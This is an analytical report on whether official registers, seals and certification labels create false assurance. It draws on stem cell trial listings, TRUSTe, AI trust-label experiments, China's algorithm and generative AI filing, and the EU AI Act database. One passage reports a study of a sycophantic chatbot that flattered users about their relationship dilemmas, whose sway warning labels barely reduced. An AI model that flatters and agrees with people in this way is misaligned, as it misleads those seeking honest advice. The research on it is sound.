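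The site already had a disclaimer in 2016 that the government made no warranties about the information. In March 2017 the NIH added a more prominent one to the homepage. In it, according to a statement in Government Technology, the NIH told visitors that a listing "does not reflect endorsement" by the agency and advised them to talk to a trusted healthcare professional before volunteering. A test version of the site had a redesigned disclaimer in May 2023, according to the site's *What's New* page.

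Turner argued that a disclaimer was not enough. A patient who follows a clinic's link straight to its registry entry may never see a disclaimer on the homepage. Someone who understands that the NIH does not endorse a study may still assume that an official has checked that it is legal.

Turner wanted NIH staff to screen studies before listing them, and in particular to check that any study needing the FDA's permission had it. Turner acknowledged that this would take more staff, but it would not require the NIH to judge whether the science was good. EuroStemCell's *U.S. Businesses using ClinicalTrials.gov to market unproven and unlicensed stem cell interventions* describes a serious problem that this screening would catch: many of the listed studies charged fees, apparently without the FDA permission that federal rules require.

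Clinics can also use official names without using a register. *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses* examined 27 businesses that sold only stem cell treatments. Fifteen stated on their websites that the FDA had not approved the treatments, but four mentioned the agency in ways that could mislead readers. *Digital Archiving of Direct-to-Consumer Marketing Claims* (Turner, 2026) describes a large, continuing global market in stem cell treatments that lack convincing evidence, but it does not show how many clinics still use the database.

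### Website trust seals

Private companies also sell marks of trust. In the 2000s, websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal to display to visitors. Because the seal was optional, researchers could compare sites that had it with sites that did not, which is impossible with a register that everyone must join.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) made this comparison for about half a million of the most visited websites. Edelman judged each site's safety using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor. One test entered a new email address in every form on a site and counted the messages that followed. Another installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned it for spyware.

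Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of those without. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal. This is the adverse selection from the earlier probability example, but with real data. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reported a similar problem with search engines, whose adverts tended to lead to less safe sites than their ordinary results did.

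Complex sites might be more likely both to buy a seal and to fail a test, because they have more features to test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did worse, although the difference was smaller.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every site that did had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated trustworthy sites as untrustworthy. Of the four bad examples Edelman had named, TRUSTe said that one had never held a seal and was on its list by mistake, and that two others were no longer members. Even without all four, about 5% of the sites with seals would have failed.

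TRUSTe's point about privacy is harder to dismiss, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The results therefore do not prove that TRUSTe misapplied its standard, but they show that visitors would have been wrong to treat the seal as a sign of general safety. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter conditions. A site had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, an organisation that handles complaints about companies, and have a satisfactory complaints record. Only 3 of the 287 sites with this seal failed the tests. Edelman attributes this to the closer checks, but with so few failures, the difference from other sites could be due to chance. The stricter checks also slowed the scheme, which had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later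 closed to new applicants.

### What attracted the abuse

Easy entry made some of these abuses possible. ClinicalTrials.gov relied on sponsors' own statements, and a sham American adviser could file its form for $150. But LCF had to satisfy the FCA before it could use its authorised status, and TRUSTe's seal could cost thousands of dollars a year. Some firms will work hard to get a status that brings in enough customers. Raising the fee could backfire, because if dishonest firms gain more from looking official, honest firms will be the first to decide the fee isn't worth paying.

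Each scheme also gave its members something to show customers, such as a number, a web page or a logo. An authority can't easily take this away, because the public needs to see the entries to check whether a claim of registration is true.

Distance made it harder for the victims of New Zealand's shell companies to get their money back. Most registered firms with retail customers had to belong to a dispute resolution scheme, but a firm based overseas might ignore the scheme, and New Zealand courts might be unable to enforce a judgment against it. LCF's investors could phone their regulator, yet some received false reassurance. Customers who can't judge a product themselves may be vulnerable wherever they live, and few people can assess a bond issuer's loans or a stem cell procedure.

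Removal was slow or rare in several of these cases. New Zealand's FMA had no power to order removals until 2014, and Innovative Securities stayed on the register until June 2017, well over a year after the FMA first proposed to remove it. According to a count Edelman cites, TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years. The FCA did not stop LCF's advertising until December 2018, more than two years after the first warning call.

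These registers drew attention because people had abused them, so we can't tell from them how many registers with the same features cause no trouble. Drone registration is also cheap and easy but shows little sign of similar abuse, which fits the earlier suggestion that the commercial value of a status matters.

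## Experiments on official marks and disclaimers

People may have invested in LCF because of its official status, its interest rates or both. Experimenters can separate these influences by varying only the official mark, and can then add a disclaimer to see whether it reduces any trust the mark created.

### What people think approval guarantees

The FDA can approve a drug with modest benefits and serious side effects, as long as the benefits outweigh the risks. In a 2011 trial, the medical researchers Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin asked American adults about this standard. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* (Global Family Doctor) quotes the researchers' conclusion that a substantial share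 of the public also wrongly believes approved drugs have no serious side effects.

These people were right that experts had reviewed the drugs, but they overestimated what a drug needs to pass.

Some professionals also misunderstand what FDA approval requires. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, surveyed 226 American pharmacists in advanced clinical practice. Only 58% correctly answered at least two of three questions about the approval standards. Just 24% said they were familiar with the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" designation, which speeds up the development and review of drugs for unmet needs, but 78% correctly answered at least two of three questions about it. These questions tested knowledge, so they can't show whether the word "breakthrough" makes a drug more attractive.

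Assadourian and colleagues measured the effect of a label's wording in their supplement experiments. Among people shown an invented supplement labelled "Heart Health", 40% thought it would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 20% when the same supplement was labelled "Brain Health". Some of that 20% may have answered without much thought, which is a risk in surveys like this. But careless answers would be about as common in both groups, so they don't explain the gap.

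The label made less difference for fish oil, which most people already knew. Among people who did not take fish oil, "Supports Heart Health" raised the share who expected it to protect against heart attacks from 43% to 56%, but the label made no statistically significant difference among regular users. If people rely on labels most when a product is new to them, an official mark may help an unfamiliar AI system more than it helps a well-known one.

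An early study of online shopping found something close to a pure halo effect from a seal called WebTrust (Houston and Taylor, 1999, as described in Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025, *Formal verification for robo-advisors*). The seal covered a website's business and security practices, but it raised shoppers' expectations of product quality.

British research suggests that many people would not check what a mark on an AI product covered. In Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, published by the British government, participants took certification to mean that somebody had reviewed and approved a product. For most, knowing that an AI product was certified was enough to build trust without further information, although they wanted the certifier to be independent and expert.

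### Labels and seals on AI systems

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), 302 Swiss adults imagined AI systems making decisions or recommendations for them. Each person chose one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music or route planning. They rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and then rated the same systems again as if each system had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

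The label was real. Auditors award it after checking 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but they don't check how often the AI gets the right answer. In separate interviews with 12 people, some noticed this gap and warned that the label could lead to "blind trust".

The extra trust may have been justified, since a patient has good reason to prefer a diagnostic system that protects medical records. A patient who took the label as a sign of accurate diagnosis would be falsely reassured, but the trust ratings can't distinguish between these two responses. There was also no control group. People who rate a system, learn that it has a label, and then rate it again can easily guess that the researchers expect a higher score.

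de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. They ran three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the largest, whose participants nearly all lived in Britain, people who saw a label rated a fictional AI system's competence at 5.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.27 among those who did not. Their intention to use such systems was also higher, at 4.04 compared with 3.40.

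The label also raised a second kind of trust, in the system's goodwill and integrity, from 3.75 to 4.69. This rating averaged participants' responses to six statements, including one that the system "cares about my well-being". No audit can show that software for sorting job applications cares about anyone. But the researchers published only the average, so the increase may have come from more sensible statements. They had also told participants that a panel of experts had verified the labelled system, which is a fair reason to trust it more.

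People may respond to a mark even when they know little about how products earn it. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German-speaking adults invented smart fridges and voice assistants, most with a red, yellow or green light. The participants understood the lights to reflect seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, but didn't know what a product had to do to get a green one. Pfeuffer had actually assigned the colours at random. Participants trusted the products more with each step from red to green, and said they would pay more for those with better ratings.

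Trust followed the colours more closely among people who knew more about AI, though one might expect them to be warier of an unexplained green light. Each participant saw every colour, which may have encouraged them to give the colours more weight than they would in a shop.

Other experiments found little or no effect. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an online adviser. One group read about an AI adviser with no information on its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a testing organisation Germans know from car inspections, had certified the AI. A third read that a mathematical proof had shown the AI to work correctly, and a fourth read about a certified human adviser. Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three AI advisers. People invested an average of €51,673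 with the AI described without quality information, €54,454 with the certified one and €56,020 with the one with the proof.

The proof did change one answer. People felt they understood the adviser with the proof better than the unchecked one, even though the interview and the proposed investments were identical.

An earlier experiment, *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), also found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI, though they raised it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

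The table compares the effects in three of these studies. Each figure is the difference between average trust with and without the mark, as a percentage of the scale's full range.

| Study | Mark | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high-stakes uses | Certification label | +9.1 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low-stakes uses | Certification label | +6.6 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment, competence | Certification label | +13.2 |
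| Tausch and colleagues | TÜV certificate | −2.5 (not significant) |
| Tausch and colleagues | Mathematical proof | −3.0 (not significant) |

The "trust tipping point" theory, proposed to explain mixed results like these, doesn't fit these figures well. It holds that a label helps a product people are unsure about but adds nothing once they trust it enough. The unlabelled systems in the de Almeida and Tausch experiments both scored a little over halfway up the scale, yet the label made a large difference in one and none in the other. The low-stakes systems in the Swiss survey scored even higher without a label, and still gained from having one.

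In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that the unlabelled system had not received a certification label, which could have lowered trust in it. But in their first experiment the comparison group simply saw no label, and the difference in trust was about the same.

Evidence from online shopping is similarly inconsistent. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one group of researchers found that labels did not increase trust in online shops, but years later reported that labels were highly effective.

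### Why disclaimers fail

American supplement makers that print claims like "supports heart health" must add a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. In the surveys described earlier, about half of Americans still believed that the FDA had approved supplements or declared most of them safe and effective.

People may not read the disclaimer. One person interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues said of a label's criteria, "I often just don't read that message." Assadourian and colleagues tested a fish oil label that said on the front that the product may reduce the risk of heart disease. The qualification that the FDA requires, which describes the research as "supportive, but not conclusive", was on the back in smaller type. Of the people who saw this label, 60% thought the fish oil would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 54% of those who saw no claim and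 63% of those who saw the unqualified "Supports Heart Health". The qualified claim was therefore still persuasive. But some participants may have read the qualification and decided that supportive research was good enough, and the experiment didn't test the same claim without the qualification.

Other people read the text and misunderstand it. Of the 12 Swiss interviewees, 11 found that the label's official definition of "security" covered what they expected, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". *Common use of dietary supplements for bipolar disorder* cites work by Mason and colleagues suggesting that warning labels on supplements can make some people think the product is more effective. Perhaps they take the warning as a sign that the supplement is strong.

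Shoppers also have to notice a disclaimer among the other statements on the package. *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists' Responsibility in Professional Practice* describes a study of supplements that often promised weight loss. Those with the FDA disclaimer carried an average of 7.4 claims, compared with 5.5 for those without it, so a shopper who reads the disclaimer will typically find it alongside about seven claims. The difference doesn't mean that the disclaimer encourages claims, because the law requires it only when sellers make certain kinds of claims.

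Two recent experiments with AI suggest that a warning can have little effect even when people notice it. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read paragraphs of advice with different disclaimers and gave 378 sets of ratings. They reported that the disclaimers influenced them somewhat (3.25 out of 5 on average), but their trust in the advice averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was generally high whichever disclaimer they saw.

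The experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) was closer to ordinary use. Participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them, about a real dilemma in their relationships. One group saw no label, a second saw a basic notice that they were talking to an AI, a third saw an explicit warning about the sycophancy, and a fourth saw an explicit warning about its effects on people.

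The basic notice made no detectable difference to what people thought of the chatbot. Both explicit warnings slightly lowered trust in its performance, by 0.11 standard deviations, but the researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 was too small to matter. Trust in the chatbot's morals fell a little more, by 0.16 to 0.18. People still felt as understood and cared for as those who saw no label, and the warnings had only a limited effect on how far the advice swayed them.

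Some people would not act on a disclaimer even if they believed it. *Common use of dietary supplements for bipolar disorder* also cites a survey in which only a quarter of supplement users said they would stop taking a product if regulators called it ineffective. Many of the others may wrongly believe that the FDA approved their vitamins, but correcting them would not change what they buy.

### Explanations that changed people's choices

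Schwartz and Woloshin had more success with brief explanations. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) reports that they randomly assigned 2,944 adults to receive one of three explanations about a pair of cholesterol drugs. They wanted people to understand that the FDA can approve a drug because it improves a test result, such as a cholesterol level, before anyone has shown that it prevents heart attacks. They also tested explanations of why a new drug's safety is less certain than an older one's.

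People who read explanations of these uncertainties made better choices between drugs. The explanations worked equally well with or without advice on what to do.

Unlike the supplement disclaimer, these explanations gave readers a reason to choose one product over another, which may matter. Readers learned that one drug had only lowered cholesterol while another had prevented heart attacks, whereas a notice that the FDA has not evaluated a claim doesn't help anyone pick an alternative. The explanations were also more likely to influence people in the experiment than in a shop, because they were part of the task and did not compete with seven promises on a bottle. The choices were also hypothetical, as Medical Xpress notes. The researchers nevertheless thought the explanations were short enough for a television advert.

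The investment experiment offers a weaker hint that the placement of a disclaimer matters. Tausch and colleagues told people that TÜV had certified the AI adviser, then immediately added that this did not ensure that it functioned correctly. De Almeida and colleagues described their label without any such disclaimer, and it raised trust. The disclaimer may be why the TÜV certificate did not raise trust, but every participant who read about the certificate also read the disclaimer. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with the disclaimer removed for half of them.

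Adding information to a label can raise trust rather than lower it. In their second experiment, de Almeida and colleagues compared a plain label with one that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points out of seven. That increase would be welcome if auditors had checked all seven principles, but a long entry on an AI register, with headings such as "robustness" and "transparency", could be just as reassuring if the developer had written all of it.

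*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust in government projects. Their existing views on privacy, government and AI predicted that trust better.

### From "certified" to "registered"

No published experiment appears to have tested what people infer when they learn that an AI system is "registered". The nearest study is *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024), which surveyed 983 German citizens about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. It covered public demand for bans, audits and registration in a public database. People can want a system registered without thinking that registered systems are safe, so the survey doesn't show what they infer from registration.

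"Registered" is a weaker word than "certified" or "approved", so it would probably raise trust by less, but a larger share of that increase could be false assurance. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that experts had verified the labelled system, so there was little to misread. People who see only the word "registered" have to guess what registration involved. Suppose an audited label raises trust by 9 points and registration raises it by only 4. All 9 points may be justified, but none of the 4 are if every system must register and nobody checks the entries.

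A foundation or a testing organisation awarded the labels in the Swiss, British and German experiments, whereas a government would run an AI register. If trust in the issuer matters as much as Wischnewski and colleagues found, a register could reassure people who trust their government but not people who don't.

Some registers may list the developer but include little information about each model. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, tested whether people distinguish between certifying a company and certifying its product. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the company's development process or its overall management of AI. For low-risk uses, the certificate for the company's management appeared to work best. People may therefore be more willing to trust a product based on the company's good standing when they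 think little is at stake.

A register can also affect systems that are not on it. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had seen a labelled system rated the competence of an unlabelled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. If a law required only the largest AI models to register, buyers might distrust a smaller model that was never eligible.

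Most of these studies measured what people said they would trust, which is only a rough guide to what they do. In the investment experiment, which used imaginary money, trust explained about a quarter of the variation in how much people handed over. Later news of the adviser's gain or loss affected trust more than any certificate had.

*Certified But Imperfect*, a 2026 experiment with 644 people, found that certification raised trust and made people less vigilant before they used a system, but that the effect faded with use, according to a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI. When a certified system proved unreliable, people's expectations and trust fell more sharply than with an uncertified one. Experience could similarly correct false assurance about a chatbot that often gets facts wrong. It would help less with a rare but dangerous failure, because a model can work well for thousands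 of users before the failure occurs.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, raises the related concern that if officials treat the register as the end of scrutiny, it may appear to stabilize public trust while that trust erodes over time. This is a reasoned prediction that the study did not test by experiment.

Nearly all participants in these experiments answered as consumers, but many buyers of AI systems are companies, which can ask for test results and pay a lawyer to explain what registration means. Experts may also be harder to impress. In *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a 2026 study that OwnYourAI also summarises, the 15 lay users were more positive about certification than the 15 experts. But the pharmacists' mistakes about drug approval and the importers who passed on worthless device certificates show that people can work in a field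 without understanding its official marks.

A purchasing manager may also want a supplier to be registered without believing that registration indicates quality, because the entry will help the manager defend the decision if something goes wrong. An experiment that measured only trust would not detect this motive.

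## China's filing system for algorithms and AI models

A company that offers an AI service to the public in China must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials can force an unfiled service offline. The procedure is called *beian*, usually translated as filing, and the term was in use long before AI. Websites, including the Administration's own, also have filing numbers.

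Pi and colleagues describe the system as approval before launch. This fits the filing procedure for generative AI services such as chatbots and image generators, but "filing" also refers to a much lighter procedure for algorithms. A third procedure, called registration, is for apps that use a model someone has already filed.

### Filing an algorithm

The algorithm track began in March 2022. It covers software that recommends, ranks, filters or generates content, or that assigns work, as a delivery app does. A company has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The rules define neither phrase. Pi and colleagues report that in practice the requirement applies to every AI service open to the public.

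The company submits its name, the algorithm's type and purpose, the text it plans to publish and a report assessing its own security. The template for this report depends on the type of algorithm. The company must focus on bias, manipulation and users' freedom to choose for a recommendation system, and on national security, misinformation and harmful output for a generative one.

Under the 2022 rules, the company can file up to ten working days after the service starts. If the materials are complete, officials must grant the filing within 30 working days. On paper, this process is closer to Friedman's bare register than to an approval. Pi and colleagues themselves call the review on this track a procedural check. Officials can revoke the filing of a company that submits false materials and, in serious cases, fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

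The public sees the names of the company, algorithm and product, the category and main purpose, the filing number, and a plain-language description of how the algorithm works. The regulator does not publish the self-assessment.

### Filing a generative AI service

A generative AI service needs a second, more demanding filing. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps. The company gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office, assesses its own model and submits a safety assessment report. It also submits its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

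Officials also receive test accounts, some with the company's extra content controls switched on and some with them off. Comparing the two presumably lets officials see how much of the model's good behaviour depends on those controls.

The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company can revise the paperwork or adjust the model and try again. If it passes, the national office reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment before the company gets a filing number. A filed chatbot has therefore received much more scrutiny than a food plant that registered with the FDA.

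It is difficult to know how thorough these reviews are. Pi and colleagues worked from public documents and could not observe how officials verify what companies submit, or whether they have the capacity to do so fully. They also found no explicit legal basis for the face-to-face part of the process. The workload has grown. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 446 services completed national filing in 2025, about 37 a month. In September and October 2026, the average was about 66 a month. The Administration may have hired more reviewers, so the increase doesn't prove that each review became less thorough.

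The Administration regularly announces how many services completed filing, but not how many it refused. Without the number of refusals, a buyer can't repeat the earlier calculation for these entries. A company that fails and resubmits may have made its model safer, or may just have learned what the officials ask.

The entry can also go out of date. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had only two entries when Pi and colleagues counted, and the first had appeared in a list published in June 2024. The second may have covered the later model, but a user who saw only the first entry's number could not assume that officials had examined the version on their phone. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, yet the Administration recorded a change for just one generative AI service in September and October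 2026, when its list had more than 1,100 services. Either very few updates count as changes, or companies aren't reporting them.

### Registering an app that uses a filed model

Many AI apps use another company's model instead of their own. They send it the user's question through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and display the answer. If that model has already completed filing, the app's maker can register with a local cyberspace office instead of going through national filing.

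Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without substantive approval beforehand. Guangzhou's guide suggests a little more scrutiny. Under the guide, these apps don't need a safety assessment report, but applicants still submit blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts, and registration follows the same sequence of official reviews as filing. Practice may vary between provinces. Registered apps receive a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

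A company might use a filed general-purpose model to build an app that answers questions about medicines. The app benefits from whatever officials examined in the model, such as its handling of banned subjects, but they may never have asked it about medicines. The company also adds its own instructions and documents, and the app attracts different users. A model that is suitably cautious as a general assistant might give worse advice if the company has told it to sound like a confident pharmacist.

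*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 20 November, gives the latest official totals. The Administration also tells the makers of live apps to display the name of the model they use, with its filing or launch number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Buyers can then see whose model an app uses, but a lightly checked app can also show the number of a more thoroughly checked model, much as the sham investment advisers named a genuine registered firm. Unlike the advisers, the app has a real connection to what it names, and the law requires it to disclose that connection.

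A company that modifies a model, rather than using it unchanged, appears to need its own filing. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government reports that 109 of the city's 201 filed models are versions of already filed models that companies fine-tuned, meaning trained further for their own purposes. Requiring a separate filing for these versions is sensible because further training can change how a model behaves, but an app's instructions can also change its answers a good deal without any new training.

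Registration, the lighter track, is growing faster than filing. Between the end of 2025 and 31 October 2026, the total number of registered apps more than doubled, from 435 to 955, while the total number of filed services rose by two-thirds, from 748 to 1,245.

### Thousands of entries with a lighter check

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations in November 2025. Roughly 3,900 of the entries (about 67%) were for algorithms that provide generative AI directly to users. That number is far higher than the 748 generative AI services that had completed national filing by the end of the year, even after adding the 435 registered apps.

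The figures don't match exactly because one service can involve several algorithms, but most of those 3,900 entries probably reflect only the procedural check. A user who has heard that China tests chatbots before launch could easily see a generative AI product's algorithm filing number and wrongly assume the product was tested.

### What a number is worth

Some app stores now require an algorithm filing number before listing a new app, and have removed apps that broke the rules. Pi and colleagues say the stores were following official directives. A developer without a number can therefore lose access to customers, even though this number comes from the track with the lightest review.

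Cities also subsidise filing. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each filed algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for a false filing. A company caught filing falsely would presumably have to return the subsidy too, so the comparison overstates the incentive to cheat. Still, the subsidy gives companies a reason to file algorithms that hardly anyone uses. About 76% of the organisations on the register had filed only one algorithm, which Pi and colleagues take as a sign that most are small. For a small company, the subsidy could matter more than the customers.

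Local governments also compete over their totals. When Beijing announced that it ranked first, it described its more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total, as a foundation for its development as a "benchmark city for digital economy". Guangzhou's guide comes from the bureau that promotes local industry. These bodies don't grant the filings, and the national office's second review limits how much a lenient province could help its own companies. But a city that pays for filings and boasts about them has little reason to remind the public what a filing doesn't cover.

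The business press also reports completed filings. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), a short report on the national totals, links to separate stories about new batches in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and to one about Apple completing a filing for its AI features on tablets and laptops.

Customers may be right to prefer a product with a filing or registration number, if only because regulators are less likely to shut it down. Regulators keep policing AI products after launch. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that they dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That is several times the number of filed services and registered apps combined.

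### A disclaimer for blockchain but not for AI

The Administration has warned before that a filing is not an approval. In March 2019 it published its first list of blockchain services, which use the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. The list had 197 entries, some from large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. JD Supra's *China Released First 197 Blockchain Information Service Providers* reports that the filing only recorded information about the services and did not mean the Administration had recognised or approved any company, product or service. It also reports that companies could not use the filing for commercial purposes. China Banking News reports both points too.

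This goes further than the American rule on medical devices, which doesn't ban every mention of registration. But the Chinese blockchain rules, translated in full in DigiChina's *Blockchain Information Service Management Regulations*, also required each company to display its filing number on its website or app. A company had to show customers the number without using it commercially, and it is hard to tell the two apart. The statement that filing does not mean approval isn't in the rules, so someone who read only the rules would have missed it.

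Some journalists missed it too. The Next Web's *Alibaba, Baidu, and Tencent are among the first 197 regulated blockchain firms* (2019) cites the official announcement, yet describes the 197 as "approved to conduct business with blockchain tech". The trade site Finance Magnates ran Abdel-Qader's (2019) report under the headline *China Approves 197 Blockchain Firms, Baidu and Alibaba Listed*. Even TechNode's *首批境内区块链服务项目公布 BATJ及多家机构入列* (2019), which did mention the disclaimer, merged its two halves and reported that filing did not mean approval "for commercial purposes". These were quick reports in English, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese customers understood the list, but they show that writers who follow an industry can report a filing as an approval within days of an official denial.

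The Administration's November 2026 notice on generative AI has no such disclaimer, and neither do the 2022 rules on algorithms. The omission may be justified for generative AI, because officials do review those services and it would be misleading to deny any approval. That reason doesn't apply to algorithms. Under the 2022 rules, officials are to grant the filing if the materials are complete, which is almost the same task they had for blockchain.

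Since 9 November 2026, one website has handled all these filings. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's announcement, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), the system covers generative AI, algorithms and blockchain, and the public can use it to look up filings. When Pi and colleagues did their research, people had to download the lists as Word documents, one batch at a time. Made-up filing numbers should now be easier to expose, but a genuine number could mislead more people if they find it on an official site that doesn't explain which review the product went through.

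Published cases of AI companies advertising a filing as proof of safety are hard to find, as are official penalties for doing so. It could still happen, because a company that prints its number in large type is obeying the law, and regulators would have trouble proving that it was also advertising. Chinese users have seen filing numbers at the foot of websites for years, so they may pay little attention to an AI app's number.

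### What the reviewers are looking for

Chinese officials check the chatbots that are filed with them, but the check is narrow. People could still credit a filed chatbot with qualities that officials didn't check.

Much of the system concerns content and public order. Whether a company must file depends on its service's influence over public opinion, not on how much physical or financial harm the service could do. The 2022 rules require companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to spread "positive energy". Applicants for a generative AI filing must supply a list of blocked keywords. Regulators measured their 2026 campaign partly by the 6 million pieces of illegal information they removed.

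The rules cover more than censorship. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, let people switch off personalised recommendations, and protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns. The national safety standard for generative AI, in force since 2025, requires audits of training data and monitoring after launch. A filing is therefore some evidence that a company has thought about security and its users' rights.

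Filing is much weaker evidence about other dangers. None of the documents on Guangzhou's list is specifically about whether a model gives accurate medical answers, helps people write malicious software or behaves reliably when it acts on a user's behalf. Officials may test for some of this as part of national security, but the public doesn't see the results. A hospital choosing between two filed models could assume that both had passed a review of their answers on sensitive subjects, but it would have to run its own tests to find out which was more likely to get a drug dose wrong.

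## European registers of AI systems

Chinese officials test a generative AI service before it can launch, whereas the European Union mostly leaves testing to the company that sells the system. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI and creates a public database for many of those systems. Separately, some European governments publish registers of the AI they use themselves.

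### Who enters what in the EU database

The EU database is for systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as teaching, policing and managing workers. *Article 49*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells or supplies it under their own name.

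Public authorities that use one of these systems must also find it in the database and register their own use of it. According to Statewatch's *Annex II*, their entry includes summaries of the authority's fundamental rights assessment and, where one was required, its data protection assessment. Private employers and banks don't have to register their use, but they may do so voluntarily under an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

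Most of the database will be open to the public, with some large exceptions. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, go into national databases instead. If a provider tests a system in real-world conditions before launch, only officials can see the entry for that test unless the provider agrees to publish it.

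The official text in the European Commission's *Article 71* makes the Commission responsible for setting up and maintaining the database and for giving registrants technical support. It doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether the entries are true. Articles 49 and 71 also contain no statement like the FDA's that registration does not denote approval.

Providers will have to prove their identity before they register AI systems in the European Commission's database. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the trial version says that the required documents vary by country and that, after the identity check, "all you need to do is to fill in the online form", once for each system. The check should hinder shell companies like those that filed false forms with the SEC, but a real company with a bad product can still pass it.

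artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* also requires providers to keep their information up to date. American food plants have a similar duty, and auditors found inaccurate details for almost half of the registered plants they checked.

### One judgement, three signs of it

Before registering a high-risk system, a provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. These requirements deal with risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weak security and lack of transparency.

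For most systems in Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, identifies biometric systems as the only ones in Annex III that currently involve outside assessors, known as notified bodies. Biometric systems recognise or categorise people, or infer their emotions, from features such as their faces.

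When the assessment is finished, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which Europeans know from toys and electrical goods. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies with EU law, although it looks like an official seal. To register, the provider then submits a copy of its declaration. Only providers of biometric systems must also submit a notified body's certificate.

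For a hiring tool, the CE mark, the signed declaration and the entry on a government website all rest on the provider's assessment of its own product. A buyer may wrongly count them as three separate reasons for confidence.

AI in products such as medical devices follows a different route, which can involve assessment by a notified body. The database is for Annex III systems, so it will leave out many of the systems most likely to have been independently assessed.

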